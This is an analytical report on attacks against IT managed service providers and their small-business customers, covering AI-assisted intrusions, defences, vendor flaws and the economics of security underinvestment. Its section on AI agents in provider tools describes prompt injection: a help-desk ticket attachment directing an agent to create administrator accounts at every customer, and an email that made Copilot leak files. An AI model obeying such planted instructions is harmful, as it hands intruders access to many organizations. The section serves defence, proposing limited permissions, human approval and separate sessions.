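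Storm-0940 normally steals data from organizations such as governments, defence companies and law firms, and it seems to have little reason to target a dental practice. Small firms were probably on its list because they used the same backup application as more interesting targets.

### Did AI make the difference?

Microsoft and ConnectWise both strongly emphasise AI. Microsoft points out that agents can work through nights and holidays and try several routes at once. Raissipour told Kovar that warning signs that used to build up over hours now appear in bursts of seconds, too fast for people reading logs. Bolander said attackers now moved "1,000 times faster", but didn't say how he had measured this. All three have some interest in giving this account. Microsoft sells AI tools for defence against ARTEX, and a vendor that has lost control of a credential looks less careless if the attacker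 was unusually powerful.

Huntress does not dispute Microsoft's account. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* says the company's data are consistent with an AI agent and show scripted tools "steered by an operator." A sign-in log records which program connected and when, but it cannot show whether a person or an AI agent chose the next target or wrote the script.

Password spraying, which means trying passwords against a great many accounts, does not require AI. In July 2026, Collins (2026) reported such a campaign in *81 million login attempts hit Microsoft 365 accounts*. An ordinary script can make 2,900 attempts a minute, and at that rate 81 million would take 19 days.

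The attackers also did not need to hurry through the sign-ins, because at least 40 hours passed between the first one and ConnectWise's shutdown. At one minute per tenant, an attacker could have tried all 2,250 in 37.5 hours.

From 10 to 14 October, Storm-0940 tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organizations. It made more than 151,000 attempts and got into none of them, according to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026). Greig adds that nearly 98% of the responses were lockouts, so the software mostly kept trying accounts that were already locked. A day later, the group had ConnectWise's application credential and appeared to succeed in hundreds of tenants. Microsoft says ARTEX accelerated both efforts, so the change in results must have come largely from the credential. IntelFusions also notes that the group needed no new exploit.

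However, AI may have helped at two stages that this comparison leaves out. The first is the break-in at ConnectWise. If agents can survey hundreds of organizations and sometimes gain privileged access within three hours, a group can tolerate many failed attempts while it looks for one vendor with a valuable credential. A human team would have to choose its targets more carefully. Judging how much AI contributed at ConnectWise would require knowing how the group got in.

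The second is the work after signing in. Tenants differ in their users, applications and permissions, so an intruder has to examine each one before deciding what to change. If a person took an hour per tenant, 300 tenants would take seven and a half weeks of full-time work. A script can repeat the same change everywhere, but it may fail where a tenant is set up differently. Agents can adapt to each tenant and work on many at once. Microsoft reports that agents reached this stage in some tenants but doesn't say how many, so it is impossible to tell whether they did better than a good script would have.

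Speed is a poor guide to whether an attacker used AI. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the German web host Mittwald blamed AI tools for a breach of 56 customer projects but offered no proof beyond the timing in its logs. The evidence is much better for the attacks on South Korean financial institutions. IntelFusions reports that the security firm Zscaler examined the attacker's workspace and found two months of instructions to AI models. The attacker had used one model for a first look at each target and told another to check its work for gaps. Microsoft does not connect this attacker to Storm-0940. In the ConnectWise case, Microsoft names a particular framework, which suggests that it had evidence beyond timing.

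AI probably made the ConnectWise attack faster and cheaper, and may have helped the attackers get into ConnectWise. But the number of tenants they could enter depended on the privileged access that customers had given to one backup application. A person with the same credential and a simple script could have entered the same tenants on the same day.

### The stolen credentials that Todyl found

In early November 2026, the security company Todyl reported a campaign that used the same kind of access. A lone attacker was using a stockpile of stolen application credentials to enter Microsoft 365 and Azure environments at providers and their customers, according to Jones (2026), in *Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients*.

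The attacker tried 45 application identities at about 18 organizations, and at least 33 worked. The attacker used them to enter 27 organizations, including providers' customers in government, energy, food, transport and construction. Todyl described the harm more precisely than anyone has for ConnectWise. The attacker ran searches in 25 tenants, downloaded 81 files and gained access to about 2,300 mailbox items. Attempts were continuing when Todyl published its findings.

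The sign-in pattern looks like an ordinary script, although Jones describes the attacker as working at "machine speed". About 95% of the sign-ins came from scripted programs. They arrived in bursts of up to 24 in ten seconds, or 144 a minute, which is a twentieth of the rate that Microsoft reported. Failed attempts repeated exactly every 11 seconds, and an agent adapting to what it found would have less reason to keep to a fixed interval. An AI agent could have written or started such a script, but these details do not show that the attacker used AI.

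AI may still help to build such stockpiles. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published in the same week, describes attackers who used ARTEX to search the code-sharing site GitHub for application credentials that programmers had left there by mistake. AI agents then used the credentials inside the organizations that owned them. Attackers can also get credentials from a vendor. Digital Matters' *MSP Process Breach Reaches Client Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) describes intruders who used stolen application secrets to get from MSP Process, another company that sells software to providers, into the tenants of providers' customers. Todyl's attacker could have got the stockpile from either kind of source, but no evidence connects either incident to that attacker.

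The attackers had similar access in both campaigns, but the evidence that they used AI differs. This supports the view that credentials matter more than AI. One person with 33 working credentials, and probably no more than a script, entered a third as many organizations as the summer's deception campaign had in ten weeks.

### Which costs AI lowers

| Campaign | What the attackers started with | Attempts | Organizations entered | AI use |
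|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940's password guessing | Lists of accounts | Over 151,000 | None of 8 | Reported by Microsoft |
| Session theft, summer 2026 | Deceptive messages | Over 200,000 | 79 | Not reported |
| ConnectWise Cloud Backup | A vendor's application credential | Over 2,250 tenants tried | At least 173, probably several hundred | Reported by Microsoft |
| Todyl's lone attacker | Stolen application credentials | 45 application identities | 27 | Not shown |

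An attack on a small organization involves three main kinds of work: choosing and researching the target, getting in, and doing something profitable once inside. AI makes choosing and researching targets much easier. It also makes getting in easier where deception or an unpatched flaw is enough, but Storm-0940's 151,000 failures suggest that it helps much less against accounts that lock after a few wrong guesses. The work required after getting in used to protect small organizations, because few criminals would spend a day in a dental practice's files to earn a few thousand dollars, but AI agents could do that work at almost no cost.

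Attackers who target organizations one at a time pay all three costs for each one, so AI saves them money on every attack. An attacker who breaks into a provider pays for the research and the entry only once. If breaking into a provider costs less than 80 times as much as breaking into one customer, a provider with 80 customers is the cheaper route to all of them. AI changes that comparison only if it cuts one of the two costs by a larger proportion than the other. Sending a dentist a false invoice is probably easier to automate than breaking into a company that employs security staff, which by itself would favour attacking customers one by one. But many providers are tiny firms too, and the same easily automated deception works on their technicians.

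Speed gives an extra advantage to attacks through a provider, because a faster attacker can use more of the provider's or vendor's access before anyone responds. When an attacker breaks into 80 organizations separately, one that notices does not usually alert the other 79. An attacker who enters all 80 with one credential loses access to all of them when somebody cancels that credential, unless the attacker has had time to create other ways in. ConnectWise took at least 40 hours to shut down its services. In that time, one person who needed an hour per tenant could have worked through 40 tenants, while ten AI agents that each needed five minutes per tenant could have worked through 4,800.

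AI makes small organizations more worthwhile as individual targets and makes it easier for attackers to exploit a shared credential fully. An attack through a shared credential can harm more organizations in a single day, but the attacker must first obtain the credential, which is why the use of AI agents to search public code for secrets is worrying. On most days, most small firms are still more likely to face a false invoice than an attack of this kind.

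Firms can still be safer with a provider than without one. In the worked example of 1,500 firms, sharing a tool reduced average losses when the yearly chance of a common attack was below about 2%. If AI doubled each firm's own risk, to 8% alone and 4% with the tool, that limit would rise to about 4.2%. A common attack that once had a 1% chance would then have to become more than four times as likely before the firms did better without the shared tool.

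It is hard to say whether attacks on customers through their providers have become much more likely. Four separate attacks came to light between mid-October and mid-November 2026: one through ConnectWise Cloud Backup, one through the credentials that Todyl found, one through MSP Process, and the SCKit campaign. That is an alarming number for one month, but only the ConnectWise attack has a well-supported link to AI, and attackers were reaching customers through providers long before they had AI agents to help them.

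## What providers can do against AI-enabled attacks

The most useful defences against AI-enabled attacks were already in use before those attacks appeared. A false invoice written by a language model fails if the bookkeeper phones the supplier to check it, and an AI agent cannot exploit a flaw that the provider has already patched. AI mainly changes how quickly a provider must act and how many attempts its defences must withstand.

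| Defence | Attack it mainly stops | What a provider can do once for all its customers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast updates | Use of known flaws | Test each update and schedule its installation |
| Sign-in that resists phishing | Stolen passwords and fake sign-in pages | Work out the settings and handle lockouts |
| Monitoring at all hours | Intrusions already under way | Pay for the night shift |
| Tested backups | Ransomware and deletion | Run the storage and practise restoring |
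| Checks on payment requests | False invoices and changed bank details | Write the procedure, which the customer must still follow |

### Careful firms and the bias in the evidence

The UK government reports that organizations with the controls required for its Cyber Essentials certificate, which are firewalls, prompt updates and a few other simple measures, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. The controls may not account for all of that difference, because careful firms are more likely to seek a certificate and would have fewer incidents even without one. If careful firms had a 1% yearly chance of a claim, careless firms had a 10% chance, and only careful firms got certified, certified firms would make 90% fewer claims even if the certificate achieved nothing.

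*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by testing the controls instead of comparing firms. It assessed whether the Cyber Essentials controls would protect small and medium-sized firms against 200 known flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet. The controls dealt with nearly all the flaws, fully or partly. This is good evidence that basic protections stop common attacks when they are applied properly, but it provides little evidence about new flaws that have no fix.

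*Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments*, by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan (2023), matched firms' answers to security questionnaires with their insurance claims. Firms that fixed serious flaws within seven days were about half as likely to have an incident. Firms that fix flaws quickly probably do many other things well, which exaggerates the benefit of quick fixes. But firms that want cheaper insurance may claim to fix flaws faster than they do, which hides some of the benefit. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

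### Fast updates

A provider can test an update on two machines and then install it on 1,600, so each customer pays for a small part of the work. Marsh McLennan's result gives some support for a seven-day target for installing updates, half the 14 days the NCSC recommends.

Providers sometimes need more than one update to secure their software. Channel Dive reported that N-able released fixes for two flaws in N-central, its remote management software, on a Saturday in early September 2026, and another fix on Sunday. Huntress warned that servers with only the earlier fixes were still vulnerable, according to ThaiCERT's *N-able Releases Hotfix for Severe RCE Vulnerability in N-central*. Providers that used N-able's hosted version received the fixes automatically, but those that ran their own servers needed someone working on Sunday to install the latest one that day.

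### Sign-in that resists phishing

Ordinary two-step verification stops an attacker who has only a password. It is weaker against a fake sign-in page, because a receptionist who types a password there may type the code too. A security key or passkey checks the website's address and responds only to the genuine one, so it does not work on a fake page, even one that looks exactly like Microsoft's.

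*How Effective Is Basic Account Hygiene at Preventing Hijacking* (Thomas and Moscicki, Google, 2019) reports how well several sign-in checks protected Google accounts. A code sent by text message blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted attacks. A prompt on the owner's phone blocked 90% of targeted attacks. Nobody who used only security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. Google, not the user, decided when a sign-in looked suspicious enough to check, so careful users skew these figures less than they skew insurance data.

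Marsh McLennan found a much smaller benefit. Firms that used two-step verification widely were about 1.4 times less likely to have an incident than firms that did not. The two results are compatible because Google counted hijacked accounts, while Marsh McLennan counted incidents of many kinds, including those that begin with a software flaw.

Many phones and laptops can store passkeys, so the main work is setting them up and helping people who lose a device. A provider can develop a procedure for each task once and reuse it. It should start with its own technicians, since one of their accounts can give access to 80 customers' systems.

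Passkeys do not stop an attacker from taking over a session after a genuine sign-in, as attackers did in the summer of 2026. A provider can make this harder by accepting sign-ins only from computers it manages. Neither measure would have helped in the ConnectWise Cloud Backup breach, where the attackers used an application credential.

### Monitoring at all hours

Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* describes an attacker who reportedly had AI agents carry out an entire intrusion in ten hours. An attack like that could start after a dental practice closes at 6 p.m. and finish before anyone arrives the next morning.

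Round-the-clock in-house monitoring would cost a provider with 80 customers nearly £250,000 a year, or about £3,100 per customer. Most small providers therefore buy monitoring from a specialist that spreads the cost over thousands of organizations.

Good evidence on the benefits is scarce. Sophos, which sells monitoring, reported in 2025 that insurance claims from organizations with a monitoring service were on average 97.5% smaller than claims from those with only protective software on their computers. This comparison has the same weakness as the Cyber Essentials figure.

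On 31 July 2026, N-able's monitoring service detected unusual activity at a customer, according to the company's *N‑central Security Update* (2026). The investigation uncovered a zero-day that affected every version of N-central. N-able released a fix two days later, so the alert also helped protect providers that had not yet noticed anything wrong.

Monitoring also depends on keeping logs. In September, Huntress suspected that attackers had used another N-central zero-day against one of its customers but could not confirm it because the server had already overwritten its logs. A provider can avoid losing logs this way by copying them to a separate system, which also makes them harder for an intruder to delete.

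### Tested backups

Backups help against ransomware only if the attacker has not reached them. Sophos surveyed organizations hit by ransomware for *The Impact of Compromised Backups on Ransomware Outcomes* (2024) and found that attackers had tried to reach the backups in 94% of cases. More than half of those attempts succeeded. The median recovery cost was $3 million for organizations that lost their backups and $375,000 for those that did not. Part of this eightfold difference may be because attackers skilled enough to reach backups also do more damage of other kinds.

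Management software can give an attacker a route to the backups. Sophos investigated an organization that attackers entered on 3 August 2026, the day after N-able released its fix. Its report *nable ncentral exploitation results in rmm tool deployment* says that the attackers used the N-central server to reach a backup server and other important machines. Attacks like this call for independent backups.

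A provider can run one storage system for all its customers and write one set of instructions for restoring files. Practising restores also takes less work, because a technician who has restored one customer's server already knows most of how to restore the next customer's.

### Checks on payment requests

When a dental practice receives an email with new bank details for its laboratory, it should phone the laboratory on a number it already has. A cloned voice does not defeat this check, because the fraudster does not answer the laboratory's phone. The provider's help desk can protect itself the same way, by calling an employee back on the number in its records before resetting a password.

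A provider has less of a cost advantage here. It can filter email, mark messages from outside the practice and write a one-page procedure, but the bookkeeper has to call the supplier. If five suppliers a year change their details and each check takes ten minutes, the practice spends 50 minutes a year on checks. At the average reported loss of about $129,000, preventing even one such fraud in a thousand years would be worth $129 a year.

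The case for call-backs rests mostly on this reasoning, since careful trials are hard to find. Speed also matters after a mistake. In 2024, the FBI froze about two-thirds of the money in cases where it asked banks to stop a fraudulent transfer. Victims had reported those cases quickly enough for a freeze to be worth trying, so the practice should know in advance whom to call.

### A September fix and an October attack

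ConnectWise fixed a critical flaw in ScreenConnect, its remote-access tool, on 8 September 2026. *ScreenConnect MSP Servers Hit in Month-Long Campaign* (Reyes, 2026) reports that a campaign using the flaw against providers began six weeks later, on 20 October. A provider that followed NCSC's 14-day patching rule would have been protected by 22 September, four weeks before the campaign began.

Weeks after the release of the fixed version, 26.6.5, Huntress found technicians at some providers still using versions 22, 24.2 and 25.8, according to ThreatRoundup's *688,000 Requests and a 9-Second Takeover* (2026). The first number appears to stand for the year, which would make the oldest copy about four years out of date. The flaw was in the program on the technician's own computer, so a provider that updated only its server on the first day could have believed it had fixed the problem while leaving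 every technician exposed.

The attackers made about 688,000 attempts against the servers of 42 providers by 16 November, or roughly one every two and a half minutes at each server, day and night, in the hope that a technician would connect. Huntress described the attacks in *CVE-2026-84869 in ScreenConnect Exploited to Run Malicious Files on MSP Technician Accounts*, and Jones (2026) reports in *Critical flaw in ScreenConnect exploited to run malicious files* that Huntress researchers found six affected technicians. That is very few, but the attempts took almost no resources and each technician may have access to dozens of customers. In one case the attackers had their own remote-access program running nine seconds after the technician connected. Night-shift staff could not have stopped that, but a quick response could still have limited what the attackers did next.

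Even the 14-day rule would have been too slow for the earliest attacks. On 11 September, the US cyber security agency CISA listed the flaw as already exploited and set a deadline of 14 September for fixing it, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-84869* (2026). Blackpoint Cyber confirmed that the fix works, but its researchers told Greig that an attacker who hijacks a technician's session can still misuse ScreenConnect's ordinary features.

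### Thirty-three flaws and no fix

On 9 November 2026, the researcher Sean Bales published 33 flaws in N-able's N-central, with code showing how to exploit them, without first telling the company. N-able took its hosted service offline that day and told providers with their own servers to shut them down. It was still testing a fix at 7 p.m. US Eastern time (Bailey, 2026, *N-able N-central Able2Shell*).

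N-able released the fix on 10 November. *N-able Rushes Out N-central Fixes After 33 Zero-Days Go Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covered seven registered flaws and switched off N-central's built-in remote control until a later release. N-able called these seven flaws the most critical but did not explain how they corresponded to Bales's 33. Attackers had already tried the published code overnight on decoy servers run by the security firm WatchTowr.

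Two days later Bales published two more flaws, and attackers began using one of them within hours. Delgado (2026), in *N-central 4EverAble2Shell Exploited Hours After PoC*, reports at least 21 affected systems, 19 of which had the latest update. N-able said it had seen no break-ins through the new flaws. The attackers installed cryptocurrency miners, a mild outcome given how much an N-central server controls. The flaw worked only where an older interface was on, and that interface is off by default. The next update fixed 17 flaws and removed the interface, according to *N-able Ships N-central 2026.4 HF3 With 17 Flaw Fixes* (Reyes, 2026).

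Bales argued that publication makes vendors fix problems "as fast as possible." N-able's chief executive, John Pagliuca, replied that it gives attackers a head start. Both had a point. N-able fixed what it considered the worst flaws in about a day, whereas Kaseya, which learned of its flaws privately in 2021, took 81 days to fix the worst one even in its own cloud. But the code was public during the day that providers waited for N-able's fixes. A private report with a firm deadline for publication would have pressed N-able to act without exposing its customers immediately.

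We don't know whether AI helped Bales find the flaws, but it could have. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours, in a WordPress add-on used by more than 40,000 websites. But people were finding long lists of flaws in management software before AI could help, so the fact that Bales found 33 doesn't show whether AI was involved.

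### Turning off the tool

A provider that shuts down its management server cannot see failed backups, install updates or repair a customer's computer remotely. If the provider leaves the server on, an attacker may use it to reach every customer.

The worked example of 1,500 firms allows a rough comparison of these dangers. Under its assumptions, a management tool lowers each firm's yearly risk of an incident from 4% to 2%, so a day without the tool adds 2% ÷ 365, or about one in 18,000, to each customer's risk. If an attack through the server would reach every customer, the provider should turn the server off whenever the chance of such an attack that day is greater than one in 18,000. Even if a day without the tool were 100 times as dangerous as assumed, the threshold would be only about one in 180.

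Working attack code was public and attackers were already trying it, so the danger to a server open to the internet was probably well above the first threshold and quite possibly above the second. N-able's advice to shut down was sensible. The case for a shutdown weakens the longer it lasts, because updates and backups lapse and customers' other problems accumulate. It is also weaker for a server that only the provider's own network can reach, because such a server is much harder to attack.

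A provider can often turn off just the dangerous part of a tool. Before the ScreenConnect fix was ready, ConnectWise advised customers to disable file transfers, according to The Hacker News' *Rogue ScreenConnect Clients Spread Four-Stage VBScript Chain to Newly Connected Hosts* (2026). Technicians could still see and control customers' screens. To prepare for a full shutdown, a provider can keep its security alerts and backups on systems that work without the management server, and print a list of customers' phone numbers.

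Defences can also fail. On 16 November, N-able identified an intrusion affecting two of its email filtering services. *N-able Discloses ‘Security Incident’ Impacting Cloud Email Security Services* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the intrusion was unrelated to the N-central flaws. The intruder may have obtained credentials stored on one web server. N-able took the server offline and reset passwords.

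### AI agents inside providers' tools

Providers already use AI widely. BetaNews' *AI reshapes managed security services but it's a double-edged sword* reports on a survey by OpenText, which sells security products through providers. In the survey, 67% of providers used AI for customer support, 66% for technical support and sorting help requests, and 58% for detecting and responding to threats. Huntress advertises an agent that investigates every alert alongside its human analysts. In late 2026 Kaseya announced links between its management software and Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Such a link could let a technician ask which of 80 customers still have an old version of ScreenConnect and get the list in a minute.

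The best measurement of AI in support work comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer support workers at a software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Newer workers became faster and better, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality. This earlier, simpler system only suggested replies, so the study cannot show how often an agent that acts alone would do the wrong thing.

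*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) found that organizations resolved security incidents about 30% faster after adopting Microsoft's AI assistant. The researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the assistant, and the organizations chose to adopt it, perhaps while making other improvements. The study did not measure how often real attacks were dismissed, which is the most serious error in sorting alerts.

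Suppose a provider receives 10,000 alerts a month, of which ten are real. At three minutes each, reading them all takes 500 hours, the work of about three people. An agent that correctly dismisses 95% of the false alarms leaves about 500 alerts, or 25 hours of reading. If it also dismisses 2% of the real alerts, the provider misses one attack every five months on average. That may be far better than a tired technician would do, but the provider needs to know the miss rate. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to it, since an agent that dismissed every alert would be right 99.9% of the time. A provider can estimate the miss rate by having people recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts and by staging harmless test attacks.

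### Instructions hidden in a ticket

An agent that handles tickets reads text from strangers. An attacker could send the provider's help desk a message about a broken printer, with an attachment that tells the agent to create an administrator account at every customer. A technician would find this request absurd, but a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and can treat the material as instructions. This attack is called prompt injection. Alerts can also carry such instructions, because an intruder can choose the names of files that appear in them.

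In 2025 Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out information from its user's files without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. Copilot had only one user's access, whereas an agent in a provider's console may have administrator rights at 80 organizations. A malicious message that succeeded against such an agent would lead to something like the Kaseya attack, even if the management software had no flaw.

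Better models resist such messages more often, but attackers can keep trying. If an agent resists 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The ScreenConnect attackers averaged more than 16,000 attempts per provider in four weeks. A provider should assume that a message will eventually succeed and limit what the agent can do when one does.

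### Permissions, approval and separate sessions

An agent that sorts tickets only needs to read them and assign them to technicians, so its own login should not allow it to create accounts, run commands or delete backups. Instructing the agent not to do these things is much weaker protection, since a hidden message may override the instruction.

Some jobs require giving an AI agent broader permissions. A provider could let an agent block a suspicious account overnight without approval but require a person to approve anything that grants access or affects many machines. Blocking an account is easy to reverse, whereas a new administrator account may give an intruder weeks of access. The provider should still cap the number of accounts the agent can block in an hour, because an attacker could otherwise trick it into locking out users across many clients.

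Approval works only if the person giving it pays attention. A technician who approves 200 routine requests a day will probably approve a harmful one too, so the provider should reserve approval for rare and serious actions. The request should come from a system separate from the agent that shows the exact command and the customers it affects, because a deceived agent might describe a new administrator account as a printer repair.

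Using a separate session for each customer limits the damage further. When the agent opens a ticket from the dental practice, it receives a temporary login that works only there. It starts the next customer's ticket with a new login and no memory of the previous ticket. A hidden instruction could then harm the practice but not other customers. Separate sessions also prevent some accidental leaks. In 2025 the work-management company Asana took its new link to AI models offline for nearly two weeks after finding a bug that could show one organization's information to users at another. The bug may have affected about 1,000 customers.

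These limits reduce the benefit to the provider, because an agent confined to one customer cannot detect that the same stranger has signed in to five customers' systems. The provider can give that task to a second agent that reads sign-in records from every customer but cannot change anything.

### Helping customers use AI

A dental practice also needs advice on its own AI tools. Its provider can choose an approved chatbot with suitable terms for patient data, block programs that request too much access to the practice's tenant, and check which files an AI assistant could open. That check often reveals old mistakes in file permissions. If everyone at the practice has always had access to the payroll folder, an assistant may quote from it when a receptionist asks an innocent question.

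Only about half the providers in OpenText's survey felt prepared to guide small and medium-sized customers in adopting AI tools. They blamed limited resources, too many separate products and the difficulty of standardizing services across different customers. A year earlier, 90% had said they were ready to meet AI-related security needs. The two questions differ, although BetaNews calls the change a sharp decline. A provider may be confident that it can stop malicious email but not know which AI tools a customer should adopt.

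Confidence is also a poor measure of skill, and OpenText benefits if providers feel they need help. Still, 92% of them reported business growth from interest in AI, so many are probably selling services in a field where they feel unprepared. Before accepting a provider's advice on AI, the dental practice could ask which AI agents the provider itself uses, what they can reach in the practice's systems and who approves their actions.

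## Why providers and customers underinvest in security

Underinvestment in security means leaving out precautions that cost less than the losses they would prevent for everyone affected. It can happen even when the provider knows what it ought to do. If the dental practice asked three rival providers how they protect their customers, all three would probably mention backups, firewalls and monitoring. The practice manager could not easily tell which did these things well, and would have little reason to pay extra for the best one.

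Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) argued that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as technical weaknesses do. Four incentive problems affect managed services. Customers cannot judge a provider's security before they buy (hidden quality), and they cannot see how much care it takes afterwards (hidden effort). Some losses fall on people outside the contract. Customers may take less care because they think the provider is handling security.

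### Hidden quality

The economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to explain what happens when buyers cannot judge quality. In Anderson's version, a town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so only lemons remain on the market and the price falls to $1,000.

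Suppose a careful provider's service is worth $24,000 a year to a practice and costs $21,000 to supply, while a careless provider's is worth $16,000 and costs $14,000. If half of all providers are careful and the practice cannot tell them apart, it will pay at most $20,000. Careful providers then lose at least $1,000 a year on each customer, so they become less careful or leave the market.

Customers know how fast the help desk answers and whether it recovered the file they deleted, but not whether one stolen login would open the systems of all the provider's customers. A provider therefore has more reason to spend money on quick answers than on separate administrator accounts. The provider may not know how secure it is either. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) points out that software vendors often don't know how secure their own products are, and a provider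 can easily forget an old add-on.

Certificates could help, but Anderson warns that a company that pays for its own evaluation will look for the most lenient evaluator. Anderson and Moore cite a study in which about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of those certified by one large company. Dubious sites had more to gain from looking respectable, so they were more likely to seek certification. A certificate for providers could avoid this problem if the inspector tests their systems and can lose its licence for careless work.

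### Hidden effort

Even if the provider had an accurate certificate when the practice signed, it could neglect the practice's backups a month later. The practice would still get its two-page report and might not notice until it needed the backups. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss or cannot see the effort.

The best-known evidence of how liability affects computer security comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof fell on the customer and was almost impossible to meet. Anderson reports that banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud despite spending less on security. A comparison of four countries cannot rule out other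 causes, but it shows that high security spending is poor evidence that a bank is being careful.

### Losses that fall on others

If an intruder publishes the practice's records, the patients suffer, though they had no say in choosing the provider. Even if the practice and the provider knew everything about each other's security, they could still spend too little to protect those patients. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people who would happily pay $100 to protect their own computers would hardly pay $1 to stop those computers from being used to attack Amazon.

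Courts can shift some of these losses back to providers. A patient sued Northeast Spine & Sports Medicine, an orthopaedic practice, over a 2024 breach, and the practice made claims against its provider, CompassMSP. In January 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss those claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Northeast Spine Advances Data Breach Suit Against IT Provider* (2026). A provider faces this pressure only when a patient sues the practice and the practice then pursues the provider.

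### Customers who take less care

A bookkeeper who trusts the provider's email filter may stop phoning suppliers about new bank details. If the filter misses 5% of false invoices and a bookkeeper who phones misses 10% of those that arrive, one in 200 succeeds, compared with one in 20 if the bookkeeper stops phoning and catches none.

In other cases, the less careful side determines the outcome. Anderson and Moore compare this to a medieval city in which each family guards one stretch of the wall, so the laziest family determines how safe everyone is. Even if the provider protects its own accounts perfectly, an intruder can still get in through a password that two receptionists share. We lack good measurements of how much customers relax after hiring a provider, so the case for this problem rests more on reasoning than the case for the other three.

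| Problem | At the dental practice | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden quality | The manager cannot tell a careful provider from a careless one | A reliable test before signing |
| Hidden effort | The provider stops testing backups | Checks during the contract |
| Losses that fall on others | Patients suffer when their records leak | Liability to patients, or a legal duty |
| Customers who take less care | The bookkeeper stops phoning suppliers | A written list of who does what |

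### What a shared breach costs the provider

In this invented example, a provider has 80 customers that each pay $24,000 a year, and its contracts cap its liability to each customer at one year's fees. If a breach costs every customer $120,000, their losses total $9.6 million, but the provider owes them at most $1.92 million, which is its annual revenue.

Cutting the yearly chance of such a breach by one percentage point, say from 3% to 2%, prevents an average of $96,000 a year in losses, but the provider's share of that saving is only $19,200. If a precaution that does this costs $60,000 a year, or $750 per customer, it costs less than the losses it prevents. Yet a provider that paid for it alone would be $40,800 a year worse off. The provider could raise its fees by 3% to cover the cost, but a rival could make the same promises without taking the precaution.

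A provider's concern for its reputation narrows the gap. If the breach also destroyed the provider's business, worth another $1.92 million, the precaution would be worth $38,400 a year to the provider, still well below both $60,000 and $96,000. The business would have to be worth $7.68 million, or four years' revenue, to close the gap. But a breach may not destroy the business. Progressive Computing, whose 80 customers all suffered in the Kaseya attack, was still serving customers five years later. If the provider lost only a quarter of its business, the precaution would be worth $24,000 a year to it.

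Insolvency widens the gap further because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the provider has $400,000 in assets besides the value of its business, and its customers leave after the breach. They can collect only $5,000 each, even if the contract entitles them to more. The owners lose $2.32 million in total, including the value of the business, and removing the liability cap would not increase that loss.

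Liability insurance would let the customers collect the full $1.92 million. But the insurer would bear that loss instead of the provider. Unless the insurer charged careless providers more, the provider's only reason to be careful would be to avoid losing the business.

| What the provider loses in a shared breach | Amount | Yearly value to it of a one-point cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Capped liability | $1.92 million | $19,200 |
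| Capped liability and its business | $3.84 million | $38,400 |
| Everything it owns, without insurance | $2.32 million | $23,200 |
| Only its business, because insurance pays the customers | $1.92 million | $19,200 |
| For comparison, all the customers' losses | $9.6 million | $96,000 |

Some providers may be more careful than these averages suggest. An owner whose savings are all in the firm may pay well over $19,200 to avoid losing them. Many owners also know their customers personally, and may take more care to protect them for that reason.

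### Models of outsourced security

Hui, Hui and Yue (2012), in *Information Security Outsourcing with System Interdependency and Mandatory Security Requirement*, model organizations that can meet a security standard by hiring a specialist security provider. Customers of the same provider become exposed to one another's risks, and the provider and its customers each act in their own interest. In this model, a mandatory requirement makes the provider work harder but also leads it to take on more customers, so more organizations get its protection and share the risk.

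In a hypothetical example, a requirement cuts the yearly chance of a shared breach from 2% to 1.5%, while the provider grows from 80 customers to 120. Each original customer is safer, but the expected number of customers caught in a shared breach rises from 1.6 to 1.8 a year, and the worst possible loss rises from $9.6 million to $14.4 million. The requirement could still be worthwhile, because the 40 new customers may be better off than they were alone.

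The model of Hui and colleagues shows which way self-interested firms would move, but not how far. A provider with 12 staff could not take on 40 customers quickly, and a provider that also runs its customers' email and laptops has more access than a security specialist may need.

Anderson and Moore describe a model by Varian in which adding participants makes a system less reliable if the weakest participant determines its security. A provider can face this problem as it hires more technicians. If each technician has a 1% yearly chance of losing a login that opens every customer's systems, a firm with eight technicians has an 8% chance of losing at least one login in a year, and a firm with 40 has a 33% chance.

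Ke, Hui and Yue (2013), in *Information security as a credence good*, consider a provider that both diagnoses the customer's risks and sells the treatment. A credence good is one whose buyer relies on the seller to say what is needed, as with many car repairs. Suppose a customer has a 1% yearly chance of a $120,000 loss, and a product costing $2,000 a year would halve that chance. The product is worth $600 a year to the customer. If the provider claims that the chance is 4%, the product appears to be worth $2,400, so the customer buys it. A customer can therefore overspend on security products even when its provider underinvests in protecting its own access to the customer's systems.

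### What customers can recover

The cap in the example is realistic. Many commercial agreements limit liability to the fees paid, according to the law firm Offit Kurman, and the trade news site ChannelE2E reports a lawyer's advice that providers should make such clauses specific and conspicuous. Loeb & Loeb's *Navigating Service Provider Liability in Managed Security Services Agreements* (2024) explains that when a security provider fails at its job under such terms, the customer typically cannot recover losses above the cap.

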